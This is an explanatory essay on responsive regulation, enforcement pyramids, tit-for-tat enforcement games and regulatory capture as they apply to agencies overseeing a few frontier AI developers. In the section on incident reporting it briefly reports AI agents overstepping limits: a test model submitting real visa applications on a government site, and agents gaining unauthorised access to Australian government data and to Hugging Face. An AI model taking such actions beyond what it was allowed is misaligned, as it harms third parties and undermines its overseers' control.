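# Responsive Regulation and Enforcement Pyramids for a Small Number of AI Developers

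## The agency, the few developers and the meaning of responsive regulation

Responsive regulation is a theory of how public agencies should enforce rules against companies. The agency's inspectors first explain the rule, give advice and ask the company to fix the problem. If the company does so, the matter ends there. If it stalls or cheats, the agency moves to warnings, then to fines and prosecution, and in extreme cases revokes the company's licence. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave the theory its standard form in a 1992 book. Regulators in many fields, including transport safety and environmental protection, have since developed their own versions.

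Enforcement is unusual in artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, the frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models. Any agency that oversees them, national or international, must learn largely from these companies what a new model can do and what has gone wrong with earlier ones. It must then deal with the same companies, and often the same people, over the next model.

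### The developers and what they report

On most counts, the American frontier developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI among the leading Chinese ones. The group has no sharp boundary, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the American total at five to ten firms. The number is low partly because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Lawmakers use numerical thresholds to define the group. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more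 than $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company owes the public and the state several kinds of document. Its safety framework describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. With each new model it publishes a report, which for the largest developers also covers their risk assessments. It must also report serious incidents. New York will allow 72 hours for this, or 24 in some cases. California allows 15 days under SB 53, a similar act in force since January 2026, and Illinois will add independent audits from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will also require quarterly summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally.

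All of this paperwork starts inside the company, and outsiders have few ways to check it. California's approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to test the claims. Britain's AI Security Institute lacks that power. It is one of the strongest public testing bodies, but it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also points out that most of the leading models come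 from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

Incidents are harder to check than test results, because an outsider with access to a model can in principle rerun a test, while an accident during training leaves most of its traces on the company's own machines. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. In an Australian case that went less well, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and from three other systems. OpenAI learned of it in August and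 told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

Both are self-reports, meaning a firm's own disclosures of an incident, a test result or a breach. Both governments seem to have depended on the developer for the timing and content. Reporting duties do not remove that dependence, because someone has to decide which events count. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Californian officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reports, though OpenAI notified the European Union. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

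### Persuasion against deterrence

Suppose a developer files an incident report three weeks late. One agency might call, ask what happened and help the company fix its procedure, while another might open an investigation and seek a fine.

The telephone call is enforcement by persuasion. *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence* (Gunningham, 2015) describes this as a strategy of negotiation, information and education, in which the threat of punishment stays in the background until a firm proves truly intransigent. The investigation is enforcement by deterrence, in which the agency concentrates on detecting violations, establishing guilt and penalising the offender. This strategy rests on the view that profit-seeking firms take costly precautions only when the law specifically requires them and when they expect to be caught and harshly punished if they refuse.

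According to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), most regulators in the 1980s practised persuasion, while most scholars of regulation favoured deterrence. In its account, academics, both conservative economists and radical criminologists, took the regulators' mildness as a sign that industry had won them over, and regulators thought the academics had no idea how to get results. The quarrel was still sharp in 1990, when the *British Journal of Criminology* published an exchange on it. *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism* (Pearce and Tombs, 1990) attacked the idea that companies are well-meaning "political citizens" who break the law mostly through incompetence, so that agencies should act as their consultants rather than as police. It found this idea neither logically nor empirically persuasive. *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (Hawkins, 1990) replied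 that companies commit vast numbers of violations, many of them minor, and that no agency has the resources to punish them all, so some discretion, and at times some persuasion, was unavoidable.

This dispute is partly about motives and partly about how many firms an agency must oversee. Hawkins's argument from scarce resources loses much of its force when an agency oversees ten companies instead of ten thousand, but the disagreement about motives remains. Gunningham's review of the research found fault with relying on either persuasion or deterrence alone. Persuasion can prove disastrous against firms with no inclination to comply, and it can discourage better firms if they see lawbreakers go unpunished. Deterrence works unevenly, and better on small organisations than on large ones, which weakens the case for relying on it with frontier developers.

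Ayres and Braithwaite were responding to this quarrel and to a louder political one between people who wanted strong state regulation and people who wanted to abolish as much of it as possible. American environmental enforcement had swung sharply in those years. By 1982, actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. By 1984, after a public backlash, they were 30 percent above that peak. Ayres and Braithwaite called the argument over deregulation an intellectual stalemate and proposed to look at how public enforcement and companies' self-policing depend on each other.

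Ayres and Braithwaite's central idea had two sources. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a repeated game between an agency and a firm. In 1985 Braithwaite reached similar advice from fieldwork on coal mine safety, where he met managers who cared about money, managers who cared about doing right, and many who cared about both. In his 1989 seminar paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite remarked that he and Scholz had started from contrary assumptions about human motives but both recommended that an agency be tough or forgiving depending on what the firm does. The 1992 book developed that recommendation with Ayres's game theory. The phrase "responsive regulation" was already in use, and had served as a criticism. In 1984, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)*, Susan Silbey traced the failures of American regulation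 to agencies' responsiveness to their public constituencies.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known part of the book is its drawing of an enforcement pyramid, which orders an agency's sanctions from the mild and frequent at the base to the severe and rare at the top. The width of each layer shows the share of enforcement that takes place there. Ayres and Braithwaite's example has six layers. To see what each involves, suppose a nursing home ties residents to their chairs to save on staff.

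| Level | What the agency does about the nursing home |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | An inspector talks with the director about other ways to prevent falls, and comes back a month later. |
| Warning letter | The agency writes to the owner, cites the rule and sets a deadline. |
| Civil penalty | The agency fines the owner. |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutors take the owner to court. |
| Licence suspension | The home stops operating until it passes a new inspection. |
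| Licence revocation | The home closes for good, and the residents move elsewhere. |

Each move to the next harsher response is an escalation, and the agency escalates only when the milder response has failed. It returns to milder responses once a firm complies, so a home that unties its residents after the fine should find the inspector friendly again. The severest response available, here the loss of the licence, is the top sanction, which the agency mainly holds in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the harsher an agency can be, the less often it will need to be harsh, because firms that know it can impose the top sanction have good reason to settle matters at the base of the pyramid.

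The middle layers of the pyramid matter as much as the top. Some agencies have only a drastic power, such as taking a television station off the air, which everybody knows they will not use for an ordinary breach. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warnings a "broken pyramid", arguably worse than having no formal sanctions. He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, under which the regulator can issue compliance notices, obtain written undertakings, seek prohibition orders and demand fixed payments before it prosecutes anyone. New York's act has the opposite weakness, because even its largest fines are small relative to the revenue of large frontier developers. The fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500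 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large frontier developer.

The book contains a second pyramid, for whole industries. At its base, an industry regulates itself. The second step is what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, the state ratifies them, and the state steps in if the firm fails to enforce them. The third step is conventional rules with punishment at the agency's discretion, and the top step is rules with automatic punishment. Frontier AI law in the United States is close to the second step. Developers write their own safety frameworks and must follow them, although California does not require official approval of the text.

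### Strangers and regulars

A police force deals with thousands of strangers. An officer who arrests a burglar will probably never deal with him again, so the burglar gains nothing later by being candid now. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that persuasion fails in such one-off encounters. A firm that cares only about profit and expects no second meeting will cheat.

An agency that meets the same firms each month can remember which ones told the truth, reward candour with patience and punish a lie at the next meeting. Firms that know this have something to lose by lying. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then answers each of the other side's moves in kind. Gunningham concludes that the pyramid is best suited to organisations with which the regulator has frequent contact, since the strategy can only play out there. Large enterprises are easy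 to find and important enough to justify repeated visits. Frontier developers, which submit quarterly summaries and report on every new model, fit that description about as well as any firms could.

The same familiarity can also lead to regulatory capture, a persistent tilt of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by the industry's own influence. Capture can involve bribery, but it requires no crime. An official may come to see every problem as the company's engineers see it, or may hope to work there one day. A single lenient decision is not capture, and neither is leniency that an agency chooses because it works. Responsive regulation is lenient at the base of the pyramid by design, so an outsider who sees an agency and a developer on good terms cannot easily tell whether the approach is working or the agency has been captured.

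Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that anyone looking for corruption in a police force should look at the squads that deal regularly with the same lawbreakers, in prostitution, illegal gambling and organised drug trafficking. Robbers and burglars offer less opportunity for it. When the same people meet repeatedly, bribes can recur, and each side can test in small steps whether the other will keep a corrupt bargain. A traditional remedy is to rotate officers so that suspects keep dealing with new ones, but rotation also destroys the relationship on which cooperation depends.

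Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies in the 1980s and found that an agency was more likely to cooperate than to prosecute under four conditions: it oversaw few companies, those companies belonged to a single industry, the same inspectors dealt regularly with the same firms, and many inspectors had worked in the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that this pattern fits the growth of productive cooperation and of capture equally well. The study could not use results to tell which had occurred because, as Braithwaite said in 1989, its data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

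An agency for frontier AI would probably meet all four conditions. The pool of experts is small, and people already move between organisations within it. *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 guide to carrying out California's act, has 13 authors, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of the guide's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves mean that the agency and the developers will know each other well, though they are not evidence of capture.

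Supporters of persuasion backed by escalating sanctions expect repeated dealing of this kind to produce honesty, because a firm that must face the same agency again has more to gain from candour than from a successful lie. Critics expect it to produce capture, because an agency that depends on a few firms for information, staff and goodwill will gradually adopt those firms' view of the public interest. Advocates of tripartism, which gives public-interest groups the same information as the agency and a formal part in enforcement, believe that cooperation can stay honest only if a third party is involved. Others hold that some harms from AI could be so large and hard to reverse that an agency cannot start gently and wait to see how the firm responds.

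## The case for persuasion first, backed by escalating sanctions

The case for starting with persuasion rests on a view of what motivates managers. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mining and the drug industry, and on research that he and his colleagues were then doing in Australian and American nursing homes. Some homes' managers agreed to expensive improvements even where the inspectorate never took legal action. When asked why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Other owners looked after residents only as far as it was profitable.

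Many homes fell in between. Some set a minimum standard of care, sometimes a dismally low one, and pursued profit only after meeting it. Two such homes kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss, because even their standards ruled out putting people on the street. Church and charity homes often gave the best care they could until the money ran out. Individuals also changed from day to day. Over three days, Braithwaite watched one administrator act as a devoted carer, a dictator and a shrewd businesswoman.

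Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some firms comply only when it is profitable, that most comply most of the time simply because it is the law, and that every firm has both tendencies. They quote Chester Bowles, an American price-control official during the Second World War, who estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent looked real. These figures are one administrator's impression, but they illustrate why an agency might want to treat firms differently.

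Ayres and Braithwaite accept that talk of responsibility is often self-interest in disguise. They reject the view, which an economist might hold, that it always is, because a theory that explains away every apparent exception can never be shown to be wrong. They say an inspector needs to know what is motivating a particular manager at the time. They did not estimate how common each type of firm is, because they believed the same strategy suits every type. An agency overseeing five or ten developers has even less use for such estimates, because it needs to know which type each firm is. Trying persuasion first is a fairly low-risk way to find out, provided that a firm's first breach does not do irreversible harm.

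### What punishing first destroys

The book uses a taxpayer called Smith to illustrate how suspicion can backfire. Smith has misread the law and claimed too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him, he resists and stops caring what the law requires. He will probably apologise and pay if the auditor instead treats him as honest but mistaken.

Companies can react in the same way, and in industries that face constant prosecution, they teach one another how to resist. They look for loopholes, legislators write more specific rules to close them, and inspectors end up citing small, visible breaches and missing larger hazards. Prosecution also costs far more than persuasion. Braithwaite remarked that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. He added that an agency must rely on persuasion where technology changes too fast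 for detailed regulations to keep up, which is true of frontier AI.

Ayres and Braithwaite also cite psychological research, including a review of more than 50 studies, which suggests that rewards and surveillance can weaken people's own motivation to do a task once the outside pressure stops. Much of this research tested children and college students, so it is better evidence of how an individual safety manager might react to an inspector than of how a corporation will.

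Their point about information bears more directly on AI developers. Mine safety directors and heads of nursing would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors who came as friendly persuaders got evidence that let them be tough later, while those who came as tough law enforcers learned little. Frontier developers employ safety researchers who must sometimes lose arguments inside the company, and an agency on good terms with them might hear about it. The threat of punishment matters here too, because insiders talk partly because they think it right and partly because they fear being blamed themselves. They have less reason to talk to an agency that never acts on what it hears.

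### The benign big gun

Firms can exploit persuasion that isn't backed by the threat of sanctions. A firm that can negotiate over compliance has a reason to wait, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, told researchers that even firms with good records had deceived them once inspections became relaxed.

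Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency should be a "benign big gun", friendly in its daily work but able to do enormous damage. They took the idea from a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that held immense powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, and observers described its method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at extraordinary cost. These agencies also rarely or never used their lesser power of criminal prosecution.

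A regulator's power to impose severe sanctions works best when nobody mentions it. As Smith fills in his tax return, he thinks of cheating, then of trouble with the tax office, and then that cheating is wrong. He never calculates the odds of an audit, as he would have if he had been explicitly threatened. Ayres and Braithwaite fault OSHA for being the opposite of a "benign big gun", because its inspectors constantly issued small fines that annoyed firms without frightening them.

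When an agency does have to punish a firm, it can get the firm to help by offering a quicker return to good standing if it accepts a short, painful penalty and threatening a worse one if it resists. The American securities regulator used this method when it persuaded the broker E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay independent lawyers to investigate them and publish the results. An AI agency could ask the same of a developer that had hidden an incident, and would get an investigation that it might lack the staff to carry out itself.

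The Australian survey did not measure results, so it cannot show that large powers made firms comply. Keith Hawkins's study of British water inspectors even suggests that the appearance of power can help secure compliance. The available fines were tiny, so the inspectors played up the humiliation of a court appearance and spoke as though prosecution were certain to follow. Such a bluff works only until a litigious firm tests it, and frontier developers can afford very good lawyers. It is also unclear whether an agency could ever carry out its top sanction against one of them.

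### Scholz's enforcement game

Braithwaite's argument depends on some managers having a conscience, whereas Scholz's game assumes that firms care only about cost. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, started from two pollution cases he had investigated in California. In one district, a company changed its production process instead of installing the legally required scrubber. This cut hydrocarbon emissions further than the scrubber would have, at considerably lower cost, and the local agency tacitly allowed it. In another district, a company and the agency fought over a similar rule for years. The company eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

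In Scholz's illustration, cooperation removes 100 tons of pollution a year and costs the company $2 million, while litigation removes 75 tons and costs it $3 million. Both sides do better by cooperating than by litigating, but each can gain by betraying the other. The company could exaggerate its results, spend $1 million and remove only 50 tons. The agency could welcome the new process and then demand the scrubber anyway, which would remove 125 tons and cost the company $4 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the company and agency meet only once, each does better by betrayal whatever the other does, so they end up in court.

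The same structure applies to a developer that must report serious incidents. An agency that trusts the developer accepts its reports, asks questions and gives it time to fix problems. An agency that has turned harsh investigates everything and seeks the maximum penalty. The table gives illustrative payoffs to the developer in a single round, such as one reporting period.

| | Agency trusts | Agency enforces harshly |
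|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3 | 0 |
| Developer evades | 5 | 1 |

The developer does best by evading a trusting agency, because it avoids the trouble and embarrassment of reporting. It does worst by complying under harsh enforcement, because it hands over evidence that the agency uses against it. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat. It trusts the developer in the first round. In each later round, it trusts the developer if the developer complied in the previous round and treats it harshly if the developer evaded.

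The outcome depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a firm values its next round of dealings relative to the present one. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 today. In Scholz's version, d combines the firm's ordinary cost of capital with its estimate of the chance of a next round. He thought d would be about 0.8 for a typical industrial company.

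A developer that always complies earns 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A developer that always evades earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, that is, d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

A cleverer developer alternates. It evades, complies while the agency is harsh, regains its trust and evades again. It earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − d²). Compliance matches this when

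3(1 + d) ≥ 5, that is, d ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit for tat therefore keeps the developer compliant if d is at least 2/3, the larger of the two values. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had proved that if neither constant evasion nor alternation beats tit for tat, no other strategy does. Forgiveness also matters, because without it a developer that had evaded would have no reason to return to compliance. A developer that evaded in the last round and now faces a harsh agency can comply, earning 0 for one round and 3 in every later round, or keep evading and earn 1 a round. Complying is worthwhile if d is at least 1/3.

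The alternating developer also shows why an agency needs a pyramid of sanctions as well as a large fine. A heavier fine for evading during a crackdown would not deter this developer, because it always complies during crackdowns, but a longer crackdown would. If one evasion led to two harsh rounds instead of one, alternating would stop being worthwhile at a d of about 0.46 rather than 0.67. Escalating against repeat offenders has much the same effect.

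In another of Scholz's examples, firms again need a discount factor of about 0.67 before they cooperate. The requirement falls to 0.23 if cooperative firms can meet the goal by cheaper means that cut their costs by 10 percent. It falls by a similar amount when penalties are lighter for compliant firms and for firms that the agency trusts. Raising penalties on everyone by the same amount does not change it. A taller pyramid therefore brings more cooperation only to the extent that candid firms can expect to escape its severe sanctions.

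Ayres and Braithwaite take the agreement between Scholz's model and Braithwaite's fieldwork as a sign that the advice to be tough and forgiving by turns is robust. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, argues more cautiously that different institutions foster different moral reasons for obeying the law, which affects whether an agency can use tit for tat successfully. Finding out how often the strategy works requires field tests, which the arithmetic above cannot replace.

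### When the agency may never find out

The analysis so far assumes that the agency learns after every round what the developer did. An agency that relies on incident reports often will not. Scholz treated this uncertainty as a longer round. If the agency takes two years instead of one to find out what a firm did, a firm with a yearly discount factor of 0.8 has an effective discount factor of 0.64, just below the 2/3 that the developer in the table would need.

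Another approach is to let the agency catch a lie with some probability, q, in each round. To make up for the lies that it misses, suppose that it never again trusts a developer it has caught. Scholz calls such a permanent response a trigger strategy. The developer gains 5 − 3 = 2 by lying once. If the agency catches it, the developer earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, which costs it d(3 − 1)/(1 − d) in today's terms. Honesty pays when the gain is no larger than this loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, which gives

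q ≥ (1 − d)(5 − 3)/[d(3 − 1)].

At d = 0.9 the result is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, so an agency that catches one lie in nine could keep such a developer honest. This is the most encouraging number in the case for repeated dealing, because even an agency with limited technical insight may get truthful reports.

That number, however, can rise sharply when developers race. Suppose that two developers are racing to release a model, and that an honest report would delay one of them by a month while its rival takes the customers. If the race raises the payoff from evading to 13, the gain from a lie is 10 instead of 2, and q must reach 1.0/1.8, or 0.56, so the agency would have to catch more than half of all lies. At d = 0.8 the required q is 1.25, so even certain detection would not keep that developer honest. A race may also lower d, because a company that expects the next model to decide its future will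 care less about later rounds.

Permanent punishment has another drawback when the rules are vague. Suppose the agency wrongly condemns an honest developer with probability 0.05 in each round, perhaps because the two disagree over whether an event counted as a serious incident. Honesty is then worth less, since the developer may lose the agency's trust anyway. With the original payoffs and d = 0.9, the required q almost doubles, from 0.11 to 0.21. Clear reporting thresholds therefore help an agency even if they don't help it catch more lies.

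### Small fines and bargains across issues

These calculations all assume that harsh enforcement hurts firms. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998) lists limits on penalties, poor information and firms' efforts to evade among the usual difficulties of environmental agencies. Agencies that regulate frontier AI face all of them, and New York's maximum fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue.

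In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms seemed to comply with American environmental rules much of the time, even though agencies inspected rarely and seldom fined anyone. He showed that an agency can get more compliance out of small fines if it sorts firms into two groups according to their record. It inspects the trusted group rarely and the distrusted group often, and moves firms between the groups according to what inspections find.

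In an example with invented numbers, complying costs a firm 10 a round, and the firm's discount factor is 0.9. The agency inspects trusted firms one round in ten and does not fine them, but it moves any violators it finds to a watch list. It inspects firms on the watch list every second round, fines violators 6, and returns any firm it finds complying to the trusted group. The average fine for a violator on the watch list is therefore 3 a round, which is too small on its own to make the firm comply. But returning to the trusted group is worth about 15.6 to the firm, and complying gives it an even chance of returning next round. That chance is worth 7.03 after discounting. Together with the avoided fine of 3, it just exceeds the cost of 10, so a firm on the watch list complies.

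However, the firm complies only while it is on the watch list, which in this example is one round in six, and it breaks the rule again as soon as the agency trusts it. Partial compliance may be acceptable for river pollution, where each round of compliance means cleaner water. It is much less useful for incident reports, because the developers with the best records would be the ones hiding incidents. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's scheme in an experiment and found that people's compliance changed less sharply between situations than the model predicts, which they attributed to the limits of people's reasoning.

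In *Regulatory Dealing* (1999), Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman identified another source of leverage: an agency that enforces several duties against the same firm can overlook a breach of one in return for compliance with another. Suppose two duties each cost a developer 6 to meet, and the expected fine for breaking either is 4. If the agency enforces each duty separately, the developer breaks both and pays 8 in expected fines. If the agency offers to ignore one breach as long as the developer meets the other duty, the developer accepts and pays 6. The agency then gets compliance with one duty instead of none.

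An AI agency might, for example, tolerate thin quarterly summaries from a developer that reported incidents promptly and fully. It would need to pick the right duty to relax, and its threat to enforce both duties would have to be real. Such deals are also hard to defend in public, because outsiders would see the agency ignoring a known violation.

### Why a small number of firms should help

An agency that oversees thousands of firms cannot play tit for tat with each one, so it has to set standards for categories of firms. Scholz points out that a standard set for the average firm demands too much of some and too little of others, so the more varied the firms in a category, the fewer will cooperate. With seven developers, an agency could set terms for each one and keep a full record of what each has disclosed, although it would have to defend the differences in terms against complaints of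 unfairness.

Staffing levels also support starting with persuasion. Scholz reports that OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, whereas the food processing and storage division of the Food and Drug Administration had one for every 77 and California's dairy inspectorate had one for every 63. The food and dairy inspectors also had a reputation for being more cooperative. Seventy inspectors for seven developers would be ten per company, a ratio that few agencies have approached. That would raise q, the chance of catching a lie, if the inspectors understood what they were looking at.

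An agency's reputation also spreads faster in a small industry. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency can escalate fully against one firm, patiently and with plenty of warning, and count on the others to hear about it through the industry grapevine. In frontier AI, every developer would hear within the day. They would learn just as quickly of the agency's mistakes, including any prosecution of a company based on its own candid self-report.

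More frequent contact also lowers the share of lies that the agency must catch. A company that discounts the future by a fifth each year has a discount factor of about 0.95 from one quarter to the next. With quarterly reports, the required share falls to about 0.06 in the ordinary case and 0.29 in the race, assuming the agency checks each quarterly report as well as it would have checked an annual one. This advantage disappears if the company expects the dealings to end. Scholz found that if a firm foresees a change that will make cooperation unrewarding, it has reason to stop cooperating before the change arrives. A developer that expects Congress to override the state laws, or that is running out of money, may therefore stop cooperating immediately.

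Regulating only a handful of firms also carries risks. The firms can more easily agree to resist the agency together, and the agency may grow too close to them.

### Two proposals for frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a gradual approach to regulating frontier developers. Lawmakers would begin with mostly broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how each developer interpreted the principles, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

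The proposal rests on a mixed view of developers, similar to that of Ayres and Braithwaite. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but their incentives differ from the public's. Regulators lack expertise and information, yet they can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules for it. Schuett and colleagues state these as assumptions and accept that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules from the start. An agency could both tighten requirements as regulators learn more, as in their scheme, and respond more severely when a firm misbehaves, as in the enforcement pyramid.

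Tit for tat is hard to combine with broad principles because it requires both sides to agree on what counts as a breach. A developer accused of failing to be "safe and secure" can dispute the charge for months, and in the arithmetic above, disputed charges make honesty less worthwhile. Schuett and colleagues concede that principles cost more to enforce and that some requirements could be rules from the outset. Deadlines for reporting incidents are a natural candidate.

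The close oversight they call for could weaken a firm's incentive to cooperate, since lighter supervision is part of the reward. In one of Scholz's examples, the agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but no better at monitoring evasive ones, and the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Oversight that only makes more work for honest developers could therefore make honesty less attractive. An agency would do better to spend its effort on checks that separate honest reports from false ones, such as rerunning a sample of a developer's tests.

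Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should regulate the company that builds frontier models rather than each model or each use. The law could cover companies based on their spending on AI research and development, so lawmakers would not have to judge the danger of every new system in advance. The proposal leaves open how gently enforcement should begin, but it suits the repeated game between an agency and a developer. Models come and go within months, while the company keeps its staff and habits and has a reputation to lose. If an agency treated each model separately, a developer that had lied about its last model could start again as a trusted firm.

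## The case that close and repeated dealing leads to capture

In Scholz's game, the agency is a single player that punishes every lie it finds. A real agency consists of officials with careers, colleagues and heavy workloads, and an official who finds a lie may let it pass. Critics of cooperative enforcement argue that years of dealing with the same few firms make this more likely.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the idea its classic form in a 1955 book about American regulatory commissions. He thought that a commission passes through a life cycle. Public anger about an industry builds, often for decades, until Congress creates an agency. The new agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the companies it regulates have better lawyers and more at stake. The public then loses interest because it assumes the new law has solved the problem, and politicians move on, but the companies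 keep paying attention. The agency starts to value their approval and to see itself as the industry's manager. Eventually it mostly protects the companies it oversees, until a scandal revives public interest.

If Bernstein was right, an AI agency's first years would be a poor guide to its later conduct, because an agency founded in 2026, with AI incidents in the news every week, would have public support. But he based his cycle on a few commissions, and not every agency follows it. The swings in American clean-water enforcement in the early 1980s were due more to politics than to the agency's age.

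George Stigler, a Chicago economist, doubted that agencies begin by serving the public and are captured later. In 1971 he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can keep out new competitors, fix prices or pay subsidies, and the industry can supply votes and money in return. Each firm gains a lot from this exchange, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farms used many lorries and where railway hauls were long, so that lorries competed less with railways.

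### Paying for silence

Stigler's account does not explain how a firm could capture an agency that answers to politicians who could overrule it. In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole showed how a firm might get around the politicians. In his model, a supervisor watches an agent on behalf of a principal and sometimes finds evidence that the principal lacks. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can hide it, and the agent may pay the supervisor to do so.

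*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) applied this reasoning to Congress, an agency and a regulated firm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an electricity company can run its plants for $60 million a year but tells Congress it needs to collect $100 million. The agency's engineers discover the true cost. If they report it, Congress lets the company collect only $60 million. If they keep quiet, the company collects $100 million and can spend some of the extra $40 million on favours or future salaries for the engineers.

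Congress could reward the engineers for speaking up, but it would have to match what the company offers. It could also shrink the $40 million, for instance by reimbursing the company's recorded costs instead of allowing a fixed sum. The company would then gain less by hiding its true cost, but it would also have less reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole found that lawmakers who fear capture should reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation, even if that makes regulation less efficient. They also departed from the view that the highest bidder wins, because in their model an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance.

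A frontier developer benefits from that kind of ignorance, and the agency's engineer may be the only outsider who knows about an incident. Laffont and Tirole's advice is also hard to reconcile with the enforcement pyramid. A top sanction that could cost a developer billions makes an official's silence worth billions to that developer. Treating self-reported incidents mildly makes silence less valuable at the base of the pyramid, but it remains very valuable for any incident serious enough to bring the agency near the top.

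### Capture without a bribe

Most worries about AI regulation do not involve payment. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, described what she called information capture, in which companies gain control over an agency's decisions through the volume and complexity of their submissions. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so each technical filing takes up staff time. A company with a large legal department can file many more than a consumer group can.

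In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

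That result covers an agency's most public channel. An agency that enforces incident reporting learns about developers through meetings, test results and phone calls, where a developer can gain more by withholding information than by flooding the agency with it. An inspector who wants to know whether an omitted incident was serious has to ask the developer's engineers what happened, and the engineers choose which logs to show.

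The law professor James Kwak described another kind of capture, cultural capture, in trying to explain why financial regulators so often agreed with the banks before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators identified with people in finance as members of their own group, deferred to people of higher standing, and trusted people they knew. These influences can affect officials without their doing anything that feels wrong. They also weaken the usual remedies, because an official who sincerely agrees with a developer has nothing to hide and so does not fear exposure.

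### How cooperation and capture grow from the same conditions

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the features of regulation that allow cooperation to grow also allow capture and corruption. Their article *Tripartism* (1991) lists two standard remedies for capture besides rotating staff: limiting officials' discretion and giving an agency several industries to oversee. Both make cooperation harder. An official with little discretion has to enforce the rulebook, even when a developer has found a better way to reduce the risk. Folding AI oversight into a large consumer agency would make the regulator less dependent on the developers, but its staff would meet them less often and know less about them. Schuett and colleagues' proposal to begin with broad principles leaves officials wide discretion, so it carries a greater risk of capture.

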